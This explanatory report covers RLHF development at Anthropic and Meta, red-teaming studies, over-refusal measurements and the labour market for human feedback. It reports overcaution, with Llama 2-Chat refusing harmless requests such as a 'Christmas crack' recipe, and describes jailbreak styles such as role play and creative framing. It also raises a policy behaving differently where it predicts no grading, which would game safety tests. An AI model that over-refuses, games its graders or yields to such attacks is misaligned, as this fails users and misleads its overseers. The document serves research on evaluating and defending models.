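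The o3 run was meant to improve capabilities, so its results aren't evidence that training on human comparisons in 2022 had the same effect. They do suggest a limit to what fresh comparisons can achieve. Fresh comparisons correct a reward model's mistakes, but a reward-seeking policy may respond by learning what the new grader rewards and behaving differently wherever it predicts no grading. The policy could also do well on safety tests for the same reason, which would make those tests less informative.

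### Attacks by 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic trained some of its policies on helpfulness data alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. The helpfulness-only policies were far easier to red-team. This fits OpenAI's finding that InstructGPT followed instructions to be offensive more readily than GPT-3 did. Bai and colleagues said they had measured average behaviour and had not studied the worst case.

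A companion study looked at attacks more closely. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers in open-ended conversations. They attacked models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

- a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt
- a model prompted with 14 sample conversations to be helpful, honest and harmless
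- the prompted model with rejection sampling, in which a reward model screened 16 answers and showed only the two least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF against the same kind of reward model

The workers didn't know which version of the model they were talking to. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, pay for the whole collection would have totaled about $58,000 to $74,000. Nearly half of the attempts, 17,739, were made on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, because the researchers needed them to train the reward models.

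The researchers measured the success of attacks in two ways. First, they used a reward model to score each answer for harmlessness and took the lowest score in each conversation. By this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. Second, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. Across all models, workers reported success in about 35% of attempts.

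The RLHF models were trained to raise the harmlessness score, so a better score for the larger ones may partly reflect over-optimisation. The workers' ratings don't have that flaw, but they are noisy. When three other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among all four raters was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.49 when the question was just whether the attack had worked. The safest conclusion is that the training reduced harmful answers on average and that many attacks still got through. It remained uncertain whether larger RLHF models resist attacks better.

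Rejection sampling gave the most resistant models overall, though at 52 billion parameters its harmlessness score was no better than RLHF's. Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often avoided harm by being evasive. The 14 sample conversations made no noticeable difference against live attackers, although they had reduced toxic output in Anthropic's earlier tests on fixed prompts.

The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people made 80% of them, and some reused a template to finish faster. None of the attacks involved writing code, even though the models had been trained on code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character. The released data contained no attacks of this kind, and weekly helpfulness comparisons would not have revealed the weakness.

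### Why refusing was too easy to learn

RLHF did little harm to the performance of Anthropic's larger models on standard tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models generally did better after it when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well when it did. Smaller models lost ability. The larger models were less helpful than they could have been, since workers judging only helpfulness preferred policies trained for that alone.

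Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable, since the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on red-teaming data did much worse than chance when tested on the other kind. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger models did better. When the researchers gave the red-teaming data ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but only 1.5% in the largest.

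The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was worse in the trained policies. Early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive topic, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. A model can score very well on a harmful request by recognising it and replying "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes far more skill. The policy therefore scored higher on harmlessness than almost everything in the comparisons while it still had much room to improve on helpfulness. As a result, the reward model was judging responses furthest from its training data on harmlessness, and the later weekly comparisons covered only helpfulness.

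The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Red-teaming workers picked the more harmful answer each time, so their conversations became steadily more harmful. This was a good way to explore how badly the model could behave, but after the first turn the data contained no thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The reward model learned what to avoid but had no examples of anything better than a refusal. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the person out of it.

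Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to have red-teaming workers pick the best answer in future. But in early trials, workers who had to provoke harmful answers while choosing the least harmful one got confused and made mistakes. Anthropic later used AI feedback for its harmlessness comparisons, so people no longer had to do both at once.

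## Llama 2-Chat, 2023: 1.4 million comparisons in fourteen weekly batches

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that people could download and run themselves. Llama 2-Chat is the version for conversation, with up to 70 billion parameters. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists its training data batch by batch. Using a weekly routine like Anthropic's, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in fourteen weeks, nearly nine times as many as Anthropic had. Meta had to finish the safety training before release because it couldn't change copies that people had already downloaded.

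### Fewer demonstrations, more comparisons

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public collections of instructions and answers. Many of these examples were too similar to one another or too low in quality to train a good conversational model, so the researchers set aside millions of them and paid vendors for new ones. Results improved with far fewer examples, and Meta stopped collecting them at 27,540. Some vendors' examples produced markedly better models than others', so Meta had to check the examples it bought.

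The number of examples doesn't reflect the work of screening annotators and reviewing what they produced. Annotators had to pass four tests before starting. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. In the second and third, candidates had to agree with Meta's staff on about 80% or more of the questions about sensitive topics and the quality of answers. In the last, staff graded the candidates' answers to at least six prompts. Once annotators were working, reviewers read their work and approved, corrected or rejected it.

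The researchers compared 180 of the annotators' written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found the model's were often just as good, so they put more of the annotators' time into comparisons. They also reasoned that a model trained to imitate annotators can't learn to write better than the best of them.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two different versions of the model and picked one. The annotator also marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta used pairs instead of longer rankings like OpenAI's because it wanted the widest possible variety of prompts.

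| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens in the conversation and one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 799 |

The batches grew as Meta took on more annotators and the annotators got faster with practice. Four-fifths of the comparisons came from the last seven batches. Meta also deliberately collected longer conversations, so the last batch contained more than 80 times as much text as the first.

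### Two reward models

Anthropic had trained a single reward model, but Meta trained one for helpfulness and another for safety because the two aims can conflict. In Meta's examples, an answer explaining how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a user cheat car buyers scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. A single model would have to learn which prompts are dangerous as well as which answers are good, so using separate models made each task easier.

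Each reward model predicted annotators' choices better than the other on its own kind of data. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

### Why later comparisons were harder

Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons weekly to keep its reward models accurate on the current model's answers. As the model improved, annotators found it harder to choose between two answers, because both were now usually good. Over the fourteen batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share they rated "significantly better" fell.

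Close pairs were also difficult for the reward models. The figures below show how often each model agreed with the annotator's choice on its own kind of data.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

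One judgement on a close pair carries little information. Suppose people would split 80 to 20 over one pair of answers and 55 to 45 over another. The number of judgements needed to distinguish a real preference from an even split is inversely proportional to the square of that preference's distance from 50%. With distances of 30 and 5 points, the second pair needs about 36 times as many judgements. Meta's later comparisons therefore tended to give the reward models less information, while the annotators had nearly twice as much to read.

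Meta tried to get more from the clear choices by adding a margin, m, to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is largest for "significantly better" and zero for "negligibly better". If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The higher loss is the same as if the two scores were equal, so training pushes them further apart. In one test of the helpfulness model, margins of up to 1 raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.4%, and overall accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Margins of up to 3 helped slightly more on the clearest pairs but reduced accuracy on the closest ones.

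The later batches were useful. Reward-model accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended, and Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for training the policy. Meta also asked annotators for harder prompts over time, which gave the model new skills to learn.

### Five versions and a lost skill

Meta trained five versions of the chat model with RLHF, V1 to V5. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model on it. Meta also trained the smaller Llama models on these answers, so it didn't have to repeat the sampling for each size. After V4, Meta added PPO.

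For the largest model, the PPO stage took between 18 and 37 hours, compared with fourteen weeks to collect the comparisons. Meta ran between 200 and 400 PPO steps, each taking about 330 seconds.

V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. It had trained only on answers sampled from V2, so a skill that was rare among V2's selected answers could fade in V3. From then on, Meta also included the best answers from all the earlier versions, and Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem. They noticed the decline by reading poems and give no figures for it. They also say each RLHF version started again from the base model. If so, V3 probably got worse because its training data lacked good rhymes, rather than because new training overwrote an old skill.

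A developer who trains a model repeatedly must therefore keep good answers from old versions and test each new version on skills that nobody was trying to change. An average score can easily miss a loss as narrow as this one.

To save money, Meta used its reward models to choose between candidate versions and had people check only the major ones. To guard against over-optimisation, the researchers also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no divergence between the two sets of scores and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason.

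Llama 2-Chat's measured lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models put it ahead on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version's lead was smaller, but its win rate was still above 60%. In a separate test on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, Llama 2-Chat won 53% of the time.

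### Training on adversarial prompts

Safety training began with annotators writing adversarial prompts, which they thought would draw an unsafe answer. They worked from Meta's guidelines, which listed three broad categories of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or finance. The guidelines also listed styles of attack, including psychological manipulation, false premises, misspelling, metaphor, role play and languages other than English.

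At first, annotators also wrote the answer the model should have given. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and added useful information where possible. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's, and Meta switched entirely to comparisons.

Annotators then compared two of the model's answers to each of their adversarial prompts and chose the safer one, whereas Anthropic's red-teaming workers had chosen the more harmful one. This gave Meta's reward model more examples of good answers to dangerous requests. Both answers were safe in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons, only the chosen answer was safe in 18%, and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

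These comparisons trained the safety reward model, and Meta reused the adversarial prompts in reinforcement learning. During PPO, an answer received the safety model's score if Meta had tagged its prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15. Every other answer received the helpfulness model's score. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer to an untagged risky prompt could therefore often earn a high reward for being helpful.

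For difficult prompts, Meta also adapted the method that had produced Anthropic's starting policy. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before an adversarial prompt, then trained the model to give the resulting answer without the instruction. This worked well when the original answer was bad, but it could make good answers vague. Meta therefore kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

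### How much safety data the model needed

Touvron and colleagues trained six variants of the model to see what the safety data contributed. All six used the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, plus either 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples.

The average safety score rose as the researchers added safety data. The worst answers changed the most. With little safety data, the scores had a long tail of very unsafe answers, which gradually disappeared as the researchers added more. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The researchers suggested that 900,000 examples were already enough to keep the model helpful.

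By these figures, about one in ten training examples was there for safety. Meta would have needed the rest to build any helpful assistant, so resisting misuse accounts for only a small part of the data.

Meta's own reward models produced all the scores in this experiment. They were trained on the judgments of annotators who followed the same guidelines as the people who produced the safety data, so a mistake shared by both groups could raise the scores. One published example suggests this happened. A user asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The variant trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy fish or meat dish, and the safety reward model scored its answer 0.53. The variant trained with all the safety data misread the question as being about sex and lectured the user, and its answer scored 0.92.

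Some individual helpfulness scores also fell much more than the average. In another example, the user tells the model to play a woman who calls pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invites her out for a slice. When trained on half the safety data, the model agreed and stayed in character, scoring 0.81 for helpfulness. When trained on all of it, the model declined the invitation, objected to the word "abomination", and scored 0.04.

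People did judge the finished models, on about 2,000 adversarial prompts with three raters per prompt. The 34-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers about 4% of the time, a rate similar to that of Falcon, an open model whose answers were usually only a sentence or two and often unhelpful. Touvron and colleagues warn that the raters' standards probably favoured Llama 2-Chat. This test also didn't vary the amount of safety data, so it can't confirm the results of the experiment.

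### False refusals

Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the six variants' answers. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals increased with the amount of safety data but remained very rare, rising from one to eight in about 16,000 prompts (0.05%).

False refusals were far more common on 210 borderline prompts, which the researchers had written to look dangerous but be harmless. The rate on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 refusals to 57. The model refused to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet, because it treated the name as a reference to a drug. Words such as "crack" and "bomb" appear often in unsafe conversations, and the model had partly learned to react to these words instead of the request.

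Outside researchers found even more refusals with their own prompts. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that used the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and read the answers themselves instead of relying on a classifier. The largest Llama 2-Chat refused 38% outright and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% partly. Llama did worst on questions about violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game, refusing 24 of 25 outright.

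Some of these refusals came from Llama's system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. In its original prompt, Meta told the model at length to avoid harmful content. Meta stopped recommending that prompt after criticism that included an early version of the XSTest results. Removing it required no retraining and reduced outright refusals to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%.

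Later Llama models seem to refuse fewer harmless requests. On a different test, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that Llama-3.3 refused 5.4% of 340 safe prompts. The model refused only 83.75% of the unsafe ones, and models that refused more safe prompts tended to refuse more unsafe ones too.

### More than 350 red teamers

Meta also ran red-teaming exercises with more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. They had expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights and creative writing. Participants received definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then joined small teams that each focused on one category or style of attack. They wrote some prompts in languages other than English, but looked for harmful answers only in English.

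In the exercises, early versions of the model gave unsafe answers without comment. Slightly later versions often said that the request was inappropriate and then answered it anyway, a problem that further training resolved. Testers also found that early versions might refuse a direct request but comply when it was part of a creative task or phrased positively.

After each exercise, Meta studied the conversations and added them to the data for fine-tuning and for the reward models. Red teamers then attacked the next version. Meta measured progress by the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked against the previous one.

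The 90% figure shows that Meta could fix most of the failures it knew about. The hourly rate is better evidence of resistance to new attacks, because testers had to keep finding prompts that worked. But the rate would also fall if testers ran out of ideas. Even at the lower rate, 350 people would find about 160 failures an hour.

This work was a response to attacks, unlike most of the weekly comparisons. Meta had trained the 34-billion-parameter model but delayed its release because there hadn't been enough time to red-team it.

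### 196 failures found by a small model

Researchers outside Meta later tested the 7-billion-parameter model with an automated red teamer about a fiftieth of its size, a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, 2024). The small model wrote prompts, the target model answered them, and a classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be toxic. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small model for prompts that drew toxic answers.

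Earlier automated testers trained this way tended to find a few successful prompts and repeat them. Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for prompts that differed in wording and meaning from all previous prompts. Against two other chat models, their tester found about 50,000 distinct prompts that drew highly toxic answers, compared with around 500 for most testers without the novelty reward.

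It found 196 successful prompts against Llama 2-Chat. If this run used 40,000 prompts, as an earlier experiment with the same setup did, the success rate was about 0.5%. Meta had reported a rate of 0% for this model using the same toxicity classifier, but it tested a fixed set of prompts, which can't reveal failures on prompts outside the set.

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to draw toxic answers from the model, and none succeeded. They took this as a sign of the strength of automated testing. But at Meta's rate of 0.45 failures an hour, one would expect only 0.6 failures in those 80 minutes of testing, with a 55% chance of finding none. The pilot was therefore too short to show that people would miss these failures.

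The automated tester's results are compatible with Meta's for the same reason. Meta had made failures rarer, but a program that tries tens of thousands of prompts can find rare failures that would take a person many hours to find. Its prompts were also often rambling or ungrammatical, and an expert red teamer would be unlikely to write anything like them.

The two tests also counted different kinds of failure. Meta's red teamers looked for breaches of its safety guidelines, such as help with a crime. Many of the flagged answers published by Hong and colleagues are strange replies to harmless questions. In one, the model said that a cat can't be a person's friend because cats aren't sentient, and the classifier rated this 99% likely to be toxic. In another, which is more clearly demeaning, it said that a Chinese cook has no personal life. Meta's red teamers would probably have passed over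 many of these answers, so the 196 prompts shouldn't be read as 196 ways to get dangerous help.

Some of these replies may have come from the same excessive caution as the false refusals. Hong and colleagues ran the model with Meta's original system prompt, which also told it to explain when a question made no sense. In many of the flagged answers, the model treats a sensible question as if it made no sense.

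Automated testers can also exploit errors in the classifier that scores them. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that testers trained for a single goal on a detector's score often learned to score well without achieving the goal. Hong and colleagues checked for this with a different target model and classifier, and GPT-4 also labeled 71% of the answers the classifier had flagged as toxic. People therefore need to read the flagged answers to check a count like theirs. That takes much less time than finding the prompts by hand, which Meta lacked time to do for its 34-billion-parameter model. Developers now build far more general automated testers, and OpenAI designed the one in *GPT-Red* (2026) to attack models and applications it had never seen in training.

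## Buying human feedback: contracts, workers and pay from 2023 to 2026

Developers usually buy human feedback from companies that recruit workers, brief them and check their work. Meta published the size of every batch it collected for Llama 2-Chat, but few buyers disclose that much, and prices rarely become public. Lambert describes a purchase from the buyer's side, using the example of a small contract of about $500,000.

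### A six-week contract

Finding a vendor depends partly on connections. Vendors can organise only a limited number of skilled people, so they favour customers with big budgets or influential names, and a new team may struggle to get data quickly. They often discount the first batches to attract repeat business. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Vendors' standard terms also often forbid buyers to release the results openly.

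The buyer and vendor then agree on long written instructions that cover what annotators should prioritize and how to handle special cases. Annotators need to know, for example, whether to prefer a long correct answer to a short one with a small mistake. If two annotators decide this differently, the reward model is trained on contradictory choices.

The vendor delivers comparisons weekly for about six weeks, with more in the later batches. The first weeks are largely for calibration, and the buyer discards a larger share of those batches for poor quality. If all six batches were the same size and the buyer discarded the first two entirely, each remaining comparison would cost 50% more than the contract price per comparison. Because the early batches are smaller, discarding them would raise the cost by somewhat less.

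The team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks buyers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the work.

### Why more money doesn't shorten the schedule

A larger budget buys more comparisons each week but doesn't make the process much faster. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, much as AI labs plan the use of their computers. Buyers have to book workers for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance, before they know whether their model will be ready, and they can't simply postpone the work if it isn't.

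The team also has to collect comparisons in sequence, because it must train on one batch before it can collect the next from the improved model. Six weekly deliveries allow at most five of these updates. Doubling the number of annotators doubles the size of each batch but doesn't allow more updates.

Each week, the team has to load the new comparisons, retrain, test the result and tell the vendor what to change. If its software can't do that in time, the vendor keeps delivering data without useful corrections. Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the last weeks without a clear improvement and must keep collecting comparisons between answers from a model they don't trust.

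Example answers for supervised fine-tuning are easier to schedule because people write them from scratch. They don't depend on the current model, so a team can buy them early.

### Content labelling in Kenya

Some of the best-known reporting on this workforce is about people who labelled toxic text rather than comparing answers. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME magazine in January 2023, reported that about three dozen people in Kenya had labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, which began receiving the text in November 2021. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a toxic-content detector that it later built into ChatGPT. That detector is a safety classifier, so the labelling is a cost of filtering, not of RLHF.

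OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11–16% of that, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama said the workers earned between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages, some more than a thousand words long, in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the requirement was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They called the counselling rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without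 penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

Sama ended the arrangement in February 2022, eight months early, after its work collecting images for a separate OpenAI project turned up illegal material. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect such images and blamed a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit text, and others lost their jobs. OpenAI put the contracts' final value at about $150,000, which would pay for 12,000 hours at Sama's rate.

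### Lawyers, doctors and journalists

Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, also began with cheap labour, paying people in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines pennies per task to label images or answer simple questions. Perrigo (2025) reports in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* that demand then moved towards experts, especially after labs began training "reasoning" models, which write out a train of thought before answering. The most lucrative data now comes from people with PhDs who record each step in solving a problem.

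Feedback from non-experts had become less useful for some of what labs wanted. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of a feature by Josh Dzieza of The Verge, explains that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Software was an exception because a program can check whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies started paying professionals to describe in detail what makes a good one.

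In November 2025, Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) listed doctors and lawyers among the people working for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train AI models. OpenAI was reportedly also using Juilliard music students and former investment bankers. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the better-paid part of this workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

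Journalists are a well-documented case. Nieman Lab spoke to reporters who had joined Outlier, a platform that Scale launched in 2023, to supplement or replace their income as staff jobs and freelance assignments disappeared. In June 2026, the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* followed four journalists, in Canada, India, Germany and the United States. None rejected AI outright, and they said seeing how it works had made them more comfortable with it. They generally thought it couldn't fully reproduce a journalist's judgement. Their accounts suggest that some workers see the work as more than a last resort, though four people who chose to do it can't represent their profession.

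### Pay by type of work

Pay varies widely with the task. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide from a recruiting-software company, collects rates from surveys and other reports, including a rate for comparison work. AFP gives rates for specialists on Outlier, and a Mercor advertisement on JobLeads gives one for journalists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the top rate for lawyers.

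| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General labelling of images and text, United States | $15–25 | Lu |
| Specialist work on Outlier in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish | $30–50 | AFP |
| Comparing answers in computer science and coding | $50–65 | Lu |
| Writing questions about journalism for Mercor | $55–100 | JobLeads |
| Red teaming | $100–200 | Lu |
| Physicians working for Mercor | $130–170 | Lu |
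| Lawyers | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

By Lu's figures, an hour of red teaming costs two to three times as much as an hour of comparing answers about code. A developer who has to keep finding new attacks is therefore buying some of the more expensive labour in this market.

Pay for the same kind of work can also vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, compared jobs open to US residents on 4 December 2026. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times the rate of the lowest-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, advertised rates ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These rates don't account for unpaid time.

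Outside the United States, some rates are far lower. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in Germany earning $7 an hour on Outlier, less than the country's minimum wage. Some of Outlier's British job advertisements offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, and pay could be even lower during onboarding. AlgorithmWatch says workers may be paid nothing for onboarding, which it calls "wage theft".

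A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income either, because workers may get few hours. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that The Information took from a Mercor financial document. Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that number held throughout the half-year, the average payment was a little over $500 per person per week, equal to about five hours' work at $100 an hour.

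### What the leading labs spend

The most widely repeated figure for a lab's total spending on human data is about $1 billion a year. It comes from Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake, who told Perrigo in June 2025 that each of the leading AI companies spent around that much and that their budgets were growing. Lord has some knowledge of the market because Handshake sells such data, but his figure is a vendor's estimate, not from any lab's accounts, and he gave it just as Handshake was gaining business from a competitor.

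Other estimates are about twice as high or half as high. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature, notes that there are no good statistics but cites investors and industry insiders who put the labs' spending at more than $10 billion that year. About five companies accounted for most of it, which implies roughly $2 billion each. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million for OpenAI's training data in one year. This figure is closer to a lab's own accounts, but "training data" may also include material that wasn't produced to order, such as licensed text.

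Vendors' revenues provide a rough check on these estimates. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale took in $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. Mercor's revenue for all of 2025 was below the $614 million it made in the following half-year. Even if Scale met its target, their combined 2025 revenue would have been at most about $2.6 billion, some of it from customers other than AI labs. If five labs spent $1 billion each, nearly half of the $5 billion total would have gone to other vendors and people the labs hired directly. That is plausible, since Surge AI, Turing and Handshake also sell to leading labs. If the labs spent $2 billion each, almost three-quarters would have had to go elsewhere. The lower estimate therefore fits the vendors' figures more easily.

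Spending has probably risen since then. By June 2026, Mercor's monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and model developers supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year. Chinese labs appear to buy less from American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, an average of about $83 million each. That estimate excludes anything the labs buy in China.

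Epoch AI cites projections that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. This implies costs of about $9.7 billion, so $1 billion of human data would be about a tenth of the total. Epoch AI's breakdown separates computing from other costs but does not list human data separately.

### Why the total overstates the cost of RLHF

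Labs spend only some of this money on comparisons between answers. They also pay for prompts, expert-written solutions, grading guides, and simulated workplaces where models can practise tasks. Lambert names prompts and very difficult tasks as the main other uses of human labour today.

One Mercor contractor, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, worked on both kinds of project. In the first, hundreds of people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. In her next project, she rated chatbots' conversations with users on how well they followed instructions and whether the tone was right, which is closer to ordinary RLHF.

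A grading guide can also be reused in a way that a comparison of two particular answers can't, because it sets out what any answer to the question should contain. A person or a model can use it to score whatever the current policy writes, so several hours of an expert's time may produce training scores for thousands of answers. However, the policy can still learn to exploit gaps in the guide.

Some of the largest sums go to simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement-learning environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That is as much as Lord's estimate for all of a lab's human data. It is unclear how much of this spending his estimate includes, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the cost of comparisons.

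The Chinese market has moved in the same direction. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), vendors there now supply tasks, practice environments and checking programs as well as labels. A record of one user's actions in an app can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150–440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). Buyers now test whether a dataset improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is disorganised.

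In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang estimates that human data for post-training costs more than the computing, and cites Scale's growing sales as evidence of demand. But those sales include work for the US Defense Department and expert data meant to make models more capable, so they can't show that preference comparisons cost more than computing. A $1 billion budget would pay for 2,000 contracts of the size in Lambert's example, so a developer could run a substantial RLHF programme on a small fraction of it.

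### Insecure work and leaked data

The professionals hired in 2025 and 2026 generally earn far more than the labellers in Kenya did, but their jobs can end just as abruptly. Before Katya started, Mercor required her to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Managers paused her first project two days in and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. She received her next offer on a Sunday evening, had an induction call 45 minutes after signing, and worked until she had to sleep.

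Dzieza spoke to dozens of workers for the feature, and Longreads quotes one of them, a screenwriter, who called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor said in November 2026 that it had more than five million experts in its network. If about 30,000 of them work in a given week, fewer than one in 160 are working. With so many people available, a company can stop one project and staff another at very short notice, which helps explain the screenwriter's description.

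Labs' worries about secrecy can also disrupt the work. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and OpenAI and Google reportedly began winding down their contracts with it. A vendor's instructions and tasks can reveal how a lab trains its models, and Lord told Perrigo that labs don't want competitors to see which data they use. Scale replied that it was still committed to protecting customers' data, and blamed smaller competitors for spreading false claims.

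虎嗅网 reports that Mercor suffered a leak of four terabytes of data in 2026 and faced a class action. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the March attack and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by July. Contractors can also leak information, because many have worked for companies whose methods are confidential. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged in 2025 that the volume of work submitted could expose trade secrets.

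### How much of the feedback is human

Workers often don't know which model they are training. Katya's managers referred only to "the client". Leading labs don't publish how much they spend on comparisons, how many they collect, or how many of their training judgements come from people. Lambert says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections of human preferences come from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

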